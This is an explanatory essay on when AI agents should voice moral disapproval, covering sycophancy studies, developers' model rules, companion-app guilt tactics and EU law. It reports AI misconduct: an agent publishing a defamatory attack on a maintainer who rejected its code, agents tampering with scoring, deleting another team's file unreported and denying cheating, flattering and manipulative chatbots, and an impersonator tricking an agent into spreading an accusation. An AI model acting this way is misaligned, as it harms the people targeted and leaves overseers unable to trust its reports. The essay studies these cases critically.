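Fraiberger (2026) tested a much longer campaign in Nigeria, a 20-week randomised trial of video messages in which celebrities promoted better behaviour. It involved 73,136 X users who had engaged with ethnic hate speech. Hateful content fell by 2.5 to 5.5 percent, and about three quarters of the reduction lasted for the next four months. Repeated messages can therefore have a lasting effect, but these came from well-known people and did not accuse anyone in particular. Repeated personal rebukes from an unknown agent might be much less effective.

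Researchers could test whether people heed disapproval from a machine by arranging for sellers on a marketplace to receive accurate complaints for several months. They could vary whether the complaints come from labelled AI agents or from people, and whether buyers sometimes cancel their orders afterwards. If sellers stop responding only when nobody cancels, they are ignoring the complaints because nothing follows from them. If sellers stop responding to the labelled agents even when buyers do cancel, they are ignoring those complaints because they come from a machine.

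## Should an AI assistant keep its moral judgements to itself?

An agent has more chances to criticise its own user than anyone else. Suppose the café's owner tells the agent to write to the wholesaler and falsely claim that a rival has offered oat milk for 15 percent less. The agent could write the letter, write it and add a paragraph about honesty, decline without comment, decline and give a reason, or decline and call the plan shameful.

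In their published rules, OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to raise a concern where it matters and then leave the user's own decisions to the user. There are good reasons for that restraint, but research on flattery suggests that it should stop well short of telling people they are right when they aren't.

### What the developers ask for

OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how its GPT models should behave, and published the current version on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work.

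OpenAI comes closest to moralising in its guidance on people who are about to do something they may regret. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". If a user wants to send an angry email, for example, GPT can point out that they might regret it and help them think it over, but it should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the AI should warn people when they are being idiots and then let them go ahead.

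He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The false quote is harder than the angry email in one respect, because the wholesaler bears the loss, which makes respect for the owner's choices a weaker reason to stay silent. OpenAI deals with third parties mainly under harm minimisation and care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. But a model that declines to invent the quote and never objects to the plan is a second-order free rider, because it follows the norm without helping to enforce it.

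Earlier versions were more explicit about disagreement. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that its assistant may politely push back when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's own interests. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI wanted the assistant to be a firm sounding board for users' ideas "rather than a sponge that doles out praise".

Much of the Spec consists of defaults that people can change. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explained that it puts as many instructions as possible at the weakest level of authority, to "avoid being paternalistic". Users can override these implicitly, so someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has also allowed it to swear. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy basically unchanged a year later. An owner who wants a blunt moral critic can therefore presumably ask for one, and an agent that criticises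 on request isn't being paternalistic.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 21, 2026) sets out Anthropic's rules for its Claude models. It lists lecturing or moralising when nobody asked among the typical faults of an overcautious model, along with needless caveats and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. Claude should generally not volunteer its own opinion on contested political and moral questions. But it should tell people when a plan looks mistaken, and it should not deceive outsiders on a user's behalf, so it ought to decline to invent the quote. When Claude declines, it should say so rather than quietly do a worse job, though it doesn't always have to give its reasons.

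The two documents differ more in style than in how the café's agent would act under them. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic puts more emphasis on character and virtue. An agent guided by character might have more freedom to judge when a remark is worth making, and its remarks would be harder to predict.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) cites OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' published rules, using other language models as judges, and reported gaps in consistency of up to 20 percent. In one example, GPT-4.1 was supposed to be "rationally optimistic" but gave the user unrealistic guarantees. Failing to tell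 a user something disappointing is at least as relevant here as failing to hold back. OpenAI has since built its own test suite, which Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present as a way to measure how well models follow the Spec.

### Misread intent

An assistant usually knows much less about the situation than its user does. Suppose 1,000 café owners each ask an agent to tell a wholesaler that they have a better offer. Of these owners, 900 have one and 100 are bluffing, but the agent can't tell who is bluffing.

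| The agent's reply | 900 owners with a real offer | 100 owners who are bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the letter | Get what they asked for | Get help with a lie |
| Writes the letter and adds a lecture on honesty | Get the letter and an insult | Get help with a lie, and hear an objection |
| Declines and condemns the plan | Get an insult and no letter | Get no help |
| Asks for the rival's price and date so it can cite them | Get the letter after a short delay | Must drop the claim or lie to the agent too |

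Lecturing insults nine honest owners for every dishonest one it reaches, and the dishonest one still gets the letter. Asking about the rival's price takes honest owners a few seconds, makes the lie harder to tell, and accuses nobody.

Askell and colleagues recommend a similar exercise, in which Claude imagines everyone who might plausibly send a given message and chooses the reply that would work best across all of them. If the request itself reveals the wrongdoing, as when the owner says outright that no rival exists, the argument for restraint needs a basis other than the risk of misreading the request.

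OpenAI also worries about misunderstandings, such as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. An assistant that wrongly disapproves of a user does less damage than that, but the user may be more offended, because the assistant has judged them and not just misunderstood what they wanted.

### One adviser for everyone

People disagree about what is wrong, and even when they agree, they disagree about whether to speak up, as they did in the survey of 57 countries. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the position that no single person or institution should decide how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. The company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and changed some of the parts they disagreed with. Such a survey can reveal rules that many users dislike, but broad agreement with a long document doesn't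 settle whether an assistant should comment on a particular user's divorce.

The number of users makes this disagreement more serious. If 1,000 human advisers each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong about a moral question, and their mistakes are independent, about 100 of them will give bad advice, and a client who doubts one can ask another. If everyone consults a single model with the same chance of being wrong, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10 percent chance that everybody does. The average number of people misled is the same, but a client who asks the model again will probably hear the same mistake.

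This overstates the problem somewhat, since several companies offer assistants and one model can answer the same question differently on different days. A shared mistake is also easier to fix, because the developer can correct every copy at once. But the developer has to notice the mistake first, and may never do so if most of its staff share the same moral error.

An assistant's wide use gives it more reason to be humble about contested questions than about plain dishonesty. Almost nobody thinks it is fine to invent a competitor's quote, so an assistant that objects is not imposing one company's peculiar values on the world. Silence also has effects at this scale, because if a model helps with every letter that uses an invented quote, wholesalers will soon have good reason to doubt any letter that quotes a competitor.

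### How people react to being refused

Developers have a commercial reason to avoid moralising because people find it annoying. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", in direct response to user feedback. Enough people complained for OpenAI to act, but this doesn't show that they would object to warranted criticism. People who are in the wrong also have their own reasons for disliking caveats.

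A refusal can irritate people because they don't get what they wanted and because they may feel accused. OpenAI addressed the first problem in September 2025, when it replaced its earlier style of refusal with what it calls safe completion. The model helps as far as it safely can and is open about where it stops. For the café, that could mean a letter that asks for a discount but leaves out the lie about a rival. The owner would then have less to be angry about.

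It is harder to say whether the agent should add a moral reason when it refuses. If it gives no reason, its owner can't tell whether it thinks the plan is wrong, has a rule against it, or has misunderstood. Giving a reason clears this up but may sound like an accusation. In Foote and colleagues' study, Reddit users were hostile more often when the chatbot asked about their own removed comment than when it asked about online behaviour in general, which hints that feeling accused makes people more hostile. But none of these users had asked the chatbot for help and been refused.

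An agent that refuses can also give different reasons. It might say that company policy forbids invented quotes, that the wholesaler would be setting its price on false information, or that the owner is being dishonest. Only the last is a judgement of the owner. An experiment could compare these reasons at equal length and measure how much each irritated people. It could also record whether people dropped the plan or took it to another assistant, since that is the outcome that matters to the wholesaler.

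### What flattery does to a quarrel

Assistants often go beyond withholding criticism and approve of what users did, which can do more harm than missing a chance to help. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared the responses of 11 language models with those of people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often, so if people sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, the models would do so in about 60. They did this even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

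Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of such endorsement in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants talked about a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one less ready to take their side. Those who talked to the sycophantic model came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. The researchers found this effect across a broad population, not only among unusually vulnerable people or those who know little about the technology.

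Participants also rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted the model more, and were more likely to say they would use it again. Developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, so a company that follows its users' ratings will tend to produce an assistant that makes users' quarrels worse.

The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they later apologised. Repairing the relationship also isn't always the right aim, since someone whose partner has been cheating them may be right not to make peace. But the models agreed far more often than human readers did, so it is unlikely that most of the extra endorsements were deserved.

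The result only partly supports making AI models more outspoken, though it is sometimes taken as an argument for doing so. The sycophantic model did express a moral judgement, a favourable one, to people who had come to discuss whether they were in the wrong. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against false approval, but little evidence about whether a model should volunteer criticism to someone who only wants a letter formatted. They also don't conflict with Anthropic's objection to moralising that nobody asked for. A user who asks "was I wrong?" has asked for a moral judgement, so the case for restraint doesn't justify giving an answer just to please them.

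OpenAI had already moved in this direction for other reasons. In October 2025, it added a section to the Spec on respecting users' ties to other people, with examples about relationship advice, and made it a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers can override. The section discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them rely emotionally on the assistant. An assistant that always takes its user's side in a quarrel could do both. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well flatter less, but a new model won't remove users' preference for flattery.

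### Going along with a bad request

An assistant can also signal approval without meaning to. Suppose its owner says "tell them a rival is cheaper, just make one up" and the assistant replies "Which rival should I name?" The assistant hasn't agreed to lie, but its question makes sense only if it is prepared to.

Ryan Jackson and Tom Williams studied this problem in robots that talk. Their experiments, published in 2018 and 2019, suggest that when a robot asks for clarification of an improper command, people can misread its intentions and come to see the norm the command breaks as weaker, at least in that situation. The fault is in the software's design, because the part that resolves ambiguous words may ask its question before any other part has checked whether the command is acceptable.

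*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) identifies two consequences. People may blame the robot for a willingness it doesn't have, which damages their working relationship with it. They may also learn from the robot, because human norms depend on the people who follow and enforce them and, according to the paper, on the technologies people use every day. A talking robot falls somewhere between a group member and a tool. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) concludes from the same research that robots should use their influence to support good norms, including by rejecting unethical commands.

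This fits the villages in Zimbabwe, where people seemed to take silence as permission. It fits less well with the trial of chatbots on Reddit, because if a chatbot's criticism barely affects behaviour, its compliance may have little effect too. Both findings could still be true, since people may accept permission from a machine more easily than a reprimand. But judging an act differently during an experiment is very different from changing how one treats suppliers, and a robot in the room may have more influence than text on a screen.

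Whatever the size of the effect, an agent should make clear that it won't carry out an unacceptable request before it asks for details. If the request is acceptable, it can simply ask. For example, "I can only cite a real offer. What price did the rival quote?" gathers the same information as "Which rival should I name?" without weakening the norm.

### Disagreeing without condemning

That reply doesn't criticize the owner. Starr and colleagues explain how this is possible by noting that a moral belief voiced by a robot may rest on the norms people expect the robot to follow or on those they expect its listener to follow. "I won't cite an offer that doesn't exist" applies a norm to the agent, while "you shouldn't lie to your suppliers" applies one to the owner. The owner can dispute the second statement by saying that everyone in the trade bluffs, but that doesn't answer the first, because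 the agent has only described what it will do.

An agent can also explain its refusal and offer an alternative without condemning anyone. It might say, "I won't cite an offer that doesn't exist, because the wholesaler would be basing its price on false information. I can ask for a discount on a larger order instead." The owner then knows the norm and whom the lie would affect, and has an honest request to send.

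Mentioning the wholesaler may be the most useful part. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model's replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. They suggest that flattery makes people less willing to make amends by narrowing their attention to themselves. If so, an assistant could provide much of the benefit of honest disagreement by asking how the sister or the supplier probably saw the situation, without judging the user. But the two models differed in other ways, most obviously in whether they took the user's side, and the analysis can't separate these effects. A user who hears the other person's perspective but is also told "you did nothing wrong" may not change their mind.

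Giving a calm reason probably avoids most of the annoyance that worries developers, but it may not change what people do, since even Foote and colleagues' softer chatbots didn't improve their users' behaviour. It could also make a serious wrong seem minor, for example if an assistant responds to a plan to cheat a pensioner out of her savings in the same tone it uses for a padded price quote.

In ordinary cases, the evidence supports fitting the agent's response to what the user has asked for. If the owner asks whether the bluff was fair, the agent should say it wasn't and explain why. If the owner asks for help with a bluff, the agent should decline that part, give the reason in a sentence, and offer an honest version. If the owner mentions a bluff from last year while asking for help with a spreadsheet, the agent can just fix the spreadsheet.

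## When does an AI's disapproval become manipulation or harassment?

An agent can object to what someone did without manipulating or harassing them, even if the objection is unwelcome. It manipulates them when it relies on invented facts, or on feelings it only pretends to have. It harasses them when it attacks the person instead of criticizing the act, or won't stop. Many agents can also wear someone down together, even if each message is fair.

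### An agent attacks a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. He found a way to make it slightly faster and wrote this up as a practice task for new programmers. His series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), explains that the write-up took longer than making the change himself would have.

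An AI agent submitted the change from an account called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work online for days with little supervision. By the agent's own measurements, its code took 36 percent less time. Shambaugh closed the submission on 10 or 11 February 2026 (accounts differ), because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code and had reserved this task for people. Some other projects have similar rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of popular open-source projects, reports that 13.8 percent of their AI policies ban autonomous agents.

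The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and of "protecting his little fieldom" (Manita and Amari, *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, 2026). The agent also posted a link to it under the closed submission, where other maintainers would see it. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent called this a "counterattack" and listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

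Shambaugh called this response inappropriate and said that anyone who disagrees with a decision should first ask for an explanation. The agent apologised within three days, but its first post stayed online.

The post persuaded some people. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually from people who had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and later retracted the article.

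### How much did the agent do by itself?

About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. After people complained, the operator told the agent only that it "should act more professional".

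The agent's personality came from a text file, which Shambaugh reproduces. In it, the agent was described as a "scientific programming God" and instructed to have strong opinions, "call things out", not back down when it was right, and not be an asshole. The file contained no instructions to attack people. But instructions to call things out and not back down are instructions to enforce norms, and the file included very little guidance on how to do that.

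Nobody can confirm this account. The operator may have invented the file, and the only available logs show what the agent did on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The operator said they had switched between models from several companies, so it isn't clear which model wrote the post.

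The best evidence that the agent acted alone is its activity record. Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. Software was therefore very likely running the account, but the operator could have sent it instructions at any point. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

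Those odds seem reasonable, although they are one person's guesses. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warned that people were overhyping agents like this one, and that much of the activity on Moltbook, the forum for agents, came from humans posing as AI. A single case with a one-in-four chance that a human directed the agent is weak evidence that agents retaliate on their own, but much better evidence that existing tools can produce a personal attack with little effort.

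Shambaugh thinks it matters little who was behind the attack, because both possibilities are bad. But it matters for prevention, because a rule against ordering attacks wouldn't apply to an operator who ordered none and wasn't paying attention.

### Which parts were norm enforcement?

Some of what the agent did looks like ordinary norm enforcement. It stated the norm that projects should judge code on merit, not on who wrote it. As evidence of unfairness, it pointed out that matplotlib had accepted a 25 percent speedup from Shambaugh but rejected a 36 percent speedup from the agent. It then appealed to an audience. People who face discrimination do all of these things, often rightly.

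But matplotlib had reasons for its published rule, which conflicted with the agent's norm. Volunteers have limited time to review code, and a practice task is wasted on an AI agent that won't join the community. The agent dismissed these reasons as ego. The comparison was also weaker than it looked, because the maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile.

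Other parts made the post an attack:

- **Invented details.** Shambaugh says the post contained obvious factual errors of the kind language models make up. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* also records that he disputed some of its claims.
- **Guessed motives.** A closed submission shows that someone applied a rule. It doesn't show that they felt threatened.
- **Personal research.** The agent needed Shambaugh's record to compare the two speedups, and the record was public. But its own notes describe this as researching "the target", and it used what it found to build a story about his character.
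- **A stake in the outcome.** The agent was complaining about the rejection of its own code. Victims are entitled to complain, but they have more reason than bystanders to check their facts first.

Without the inventions and guesses, a short complaint would remain: "You accepted your own speedup and closed mine because I'm an AI. I think that rule is unfair." This would have been a legitimate objection if the agent had posted it once, under the closed submission. Shambaugh might not have welcomed it, since he asked agents to stay out of the debate about matplotlib's AI policy, but it would not have harmed him.

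Seth Larson called the incident a new type of harassment (Larson, *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, 2026). That fits the everyday meaning of the word, because the agent singled out one volunteer by name and set out to leave a permanent record. The post may also affect other maintainers, since those who read it learn what might happen if they reject an agent's code.

An agent can spread a damaging accusation without having a grievance against the person accused. In a test described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone impersonated an agent's owner and got the agent to email a made-up accusation against a person to its whole mailing list.

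### Guilt at the moment of goodbye

Rathbun's posts were openly hostile, but an AI can also put moral pressure on people while sounding affectionate. Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and some respond to a goodbye as though the user had wronged them. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had the language model GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

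On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellness and gave no manipulative replies, so an app can do without them.

Some of these replies hinted at a secret or ignored the goodbye instead of using guilt. About 8 percent of all replies on the five apps accused users of hurting the chatbot by leaving, and about 21 percent either did that or complained that the user was leaving too soon. The chatbots sent these replies after only four messages, so they can't have been reacting to the end of a long friendship.

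De Freitas and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. They had 1,161 people chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies, chosen at random, and could then leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
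| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

The plea not to leave quadrupled the number of messages, but guilt doesn't seem to explain why. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how guilty they had felt, and the answers did not account for the effect of any reply. Anger explained some of the extra messages. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, which produced the paper's headline figure of a 14-fold increase.

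Much of this extra engagement came from people trying to leave. In a sample of participants who wrote back after the manipulative replies, three quarters said again that they were leaving. Among those who had received the plea, just over half answered politely and about a fifth pushed back.

The plea could also drive users away. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 70 out of 100 for the plea, 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for "one more thing". Companies therefore have little reason to use crude guilt when a less obvious trick keeps people longer and annoys them less. However, the participants had no history with the chatbot, and De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt might work better on people who have used a companion for months.

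### Three messages and three accounts of manipulation

Suppose the café's agent wants its deposit back and writes to the wholesaler's human sales manager. It could send any of these:

- **A plain objection:** "You took our deposit when your stock page showed no oat milk. That was wrong."
- **Feigned hurt:** "I trusted you, and I've been miserable all day. How could you do this to me?"
- **A threat of exposure:** "Refund us by noon, or I'll publish everything I can find about you."

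Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Robert Noggle has argued that manipulators try to get people to believe, want or feel something that the manipulators themselves would consider a mistake. Michael Klenk distinguishes manipulators by their carelessness, meaning that they choose whatever works and don't care whether it shows the other person a good reason to act.

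| Message | Is the influence hidden? | Does it aim at a mistaken belief or feeling? | Is it careless about reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain objection | No | No, if the agent has its facts right | Not usually |
| Feigned hurt | Yes, unless the manager sees through it | Yes | Yes |
| Threat of exposure | No | No, because the danger is real | Arguable |

All three accounts count the feigned hurt as manipulation. The manager may well deserve to feel guilty, but towards the café that lost its money, not towards software that had a miserable day. The message would also work just as well if the stock page had been out of date and the manager had done nothing wrong. The plain objection gives the manager something to check, so it should lose its force if it is false. (Even if language models can feel hurt, an agent that has no good evidence of its own misery shouldn't use it to get a refund.)

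The threat mostly doesn't count as manipulation under the accounts of it, but it is the worst of the three messages. It openly gives the manager a reason to pay that has nothing to do with whether the café is owed money. This is coercion, and in some places it could be blackmail. A warning that the café will report the lie to the marketplace is different, because the marketplace can hear both sides and the report concerns the act itself.

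Klenk's account can seem harsh on the plain objection. Suppose a developer trained the agent only to win refunds, and it sends the plain objection because that works best on this manager. It would have feigned hurt with another manager. Klenk's account suggests that even the honest message is then manipulative, although the manager still receives a true and relevant reason. But the account is useful for judging the system as a whole, because a regulator can often find out what a company trained a language model to achieve, while it is hard to know what the model considers a mistake.

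### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), a system breaks the ban only if it meets several conditions at once:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
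3. Someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not name guilt or shaming, but either could count as a manipulative technique. The plain objection would not, because it helps the manager make an informed decision.

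De Freitas and colleagues think the companion apps' tactics fit the Act's description of manipulation. The technique plausibly does, since a chatbot that begs a near-stranger to stay is deceiving them about what their leaving will do. Harm is harder to show, because in the experiment the plea kept people an average of 26 seconds longer than a friendly goodbye did. A regulator would probably need evidence from people who gave up sleep or money because a companion kept asking them to stay.

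A neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers only systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, and it requires significant harm. It might apply to an AI companion that used guilt on a lonely 13-year-old. Manita and Amari include it among the rules relevant to AI contributors, but a volunteer who reviews code for a plotting library has no obvious vulnerability of this kind.

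It would also be hard to apply the main ban to Rathbun's post. Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code, but he didn't accept it, so the post did not change his decision. The ban might still apply if the post misled its readers. For example, an employer might turn Shambaugh down because of a detail the agent had invented, which would distort the employer's decision and harm Shambaugh. But someone would have to prove this and find the operator. The Act also generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, which might include an amateur running what this operator called a "social experiment".

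Defamation law deals more directly with false statements about a named person, but it has the same practical weakness, because Shambaugh would need to know whom to sue.

### When condemnation costs almost nothing

Complaining takes people time, which limits how many complaints they make. Suppose 10,000 people notice that a small bakery has mislabelled a cake, and one in a thousand bothers to write. The baker receives ten messages and can read them in ten minutes. If all 10,000 people have agents that object automatically, the baker receives 10,000 messages, each of which could be true, polite and in proportion to the mistake. Reading them at the same speed would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks.

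Open-source projects already have this problem with code and bug reports. Manita and Amari note that AI has made contributions easier to produce but hasn't made trustworthy human review easier. The maintainers of the software tool curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports in early 2026 because of low-quality reports written by AI. Accusations may be even harder to handle, because a person who ignores them can look guilty.

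Laws against harassment may not help much if each agent writes only once. English law, for example, generally requires conduct on at least two occasions. Ten thousand agents that each send one message might not meet that requirement, even though they would harm the baker more than one angry customer who wrote twice.

Recipients also learn less from criticism when it takes so little effort to send. A customer who spends half an hour on a complaint evidently cares and may shop elsewhere next time, while an automatic complaint shows only that some software flagged the label. If disapproval works mainly as a warning, agents that object to everything will make everyone's complaints less effective, including those from people who would have written anyway.

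Agents that share a model cause another problem, because their complaints look like independent opinions. The table shows how likely a seller is to be guilty after several agents have accused it, using the earlier stock-listing example with 5 percent of listings false and the same error rates.

| Agents that accuse the seller | Chance of guilt if the agents judge independently | Chance of guilt if they all make the same mistakes |
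|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 94% | 49% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 49% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 49% |

Agreement among three independent accusers is close to proof, but a hundred copies of one accuser are no more reliable than a coin toss. Real agents fall in between, since agents running the same model may have different instructions and see different evidence. Someone who sees only the number of complaints can't tell which column applies. This matters because people seem to respond more to criticism when several others agree with it, and a single mistake by a popular model could look like a consensus.

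The number of accounts can also mislead. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), security researchers found that only about 17,000 people controlled the agents on Moltbook, an average of 88 agents each. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts, because the site set no limit.

Shambaugh fears that one person with a hundred agents could research, defame and harass thousands of people. This is still a prediction, since Rathbun is not known to have attacked anyone else. But Shambaugh is right that fear for one's reputation, which restrains most people, does little to restrain an operator who can replace a discredited agent.

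Platforms could reduce the advantage of sending many complaints by grouping them by owner and by model, and showing the recipient one message per group. The wholesaler would then see that all 88 angry messages about oat milk came from the same café.

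## Does an AI have the standing to blame anyone?

The wholesaler could accept the café's complaint and still answer, "Who are you to lecture me?" That reply questions the critic's standing to blame. Philosophers usually say that critics lack standing if they are hypocrites, if the matter is none of their business, or if they don't belong to the moral community, meaning those who can hold each other to moral demands. An AI agent can sometimes avoid hypocrisy and have a legitimate interest in the matter. It probably can't yet belong to the moral community by itself, but it can rely on the standing of a person or firm that answers for what the agent says.

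### What blame demands

Much of the modern debate goes back to Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Philosophers were arguing about whether blame makes sense if earlier causes determine everything people do. Some defended blame on the grounds that it improves behaviour. Strawson thought this defence left something out, and turned to what he called reactive attitudes, such as the gratitude, resentment, forgiveness or hurt feelings people have in response to how others treat them. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. On this view, resentment rests on a demand that people show each other some goodwill.

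Strawson distinguished two ways of answering that demand. "He didn't know" excuses one act but leaves the person open to resentment for other acts, whereas "he's only a child" suggests that it is a mistake to resent this person at all. The wholesaler's agent would have the first kind of excuse if it had read an out-of-date stock page, while "it's only software" is an answer of the second kind.

Strawson thought we take what he called the objective attitude towards people in that second group. The Open University explains that this rules out some kinds of interaction, because some reactive attitudes are missing. We can negotiate with such a person, but we can't really quarrel with them. A sales manager who sees the café's agent as software might therefore discuss the refund with it and ignore the rebuke.

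Strawson mostly asked who can be blamed, and later philosophers asked similar questions about the person doing the blaming. One link between the two is the reactive attitudes people direct at themselves, such as guilt, remorse and a sense of obligation. Someone who demands goodwill from others normally accepts that others can demand it in return, and the objections to blame from hypocrites and from outsiders both start from this idea.

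### Cheats who accuse cheats

Fritz and Miller, in *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame*, discuss the condition that a critic has standing to blame someone for breaking a norm only if the critic is not hypocritical about breaches of that norm. In their account, hypocrites are unfairly disposed to blame others but not themselves for the same thing, which conflicts with the equality of persons. R. Jay Wallace reasons similarly that everyone has an interest in avoiding blame, and that hypocrites treat their own interest as more important than other people's. An offender who admits the offence and accepts blame for it is not a hypocrite in this sense.

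The philosopher Macalester Bell has asked why hypocrisy should remove a critic's standing when other faults, such as arrogance or pettiness, do not. The appeal to equality is meant to answer this, because a hypocrite claims an exemption from the rules, which a petty critic doesn't do even when exaggerating a breach.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents themselves cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

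The table combines figures from Gray Swan with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column shows an agent's chance of cheating at least once in 20 tasks, assuming that its chance of cheating on each task equals its average rate in the tests and that its choices are independent.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Chance of cheating at least once in 20 tasks |
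|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | almost 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | almost 100% |

Few agents would keep their standing for long if it required a spotless record, and agents may fail even Fritz and Miller's less demanding condition. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. The denials matter more than the cheating in judging hypocrisy. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that ran the tests, did not prompt any model to cheat, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

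The condition also applies to each norm separately, so an agent that games its tests could still have standing to object to a lie about stock. The vending-machine tests are closer to the café's case. In them, Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments as a written policy, and that Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. If the café's agent ran on either model, the wholesaler could fairly point to that model's own deception.

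It isn't obvious, though, whether an agent's own record should count or its model's. The café's agent may never have deceived anyone, even if thousands of other agents running the same model have. But hypocrisy is a matter of disposition, and agents running the same model share many dispositions, so the model's record is at least relevant. Developers could also test for hypocrisy directly by showing a model a false stock message, attributing it to the model in some trials and to another agent in others, and comparing how harshly the model judges it. A model that excused the message only when it was presented as its own would fail the test, even if it rarely lies.

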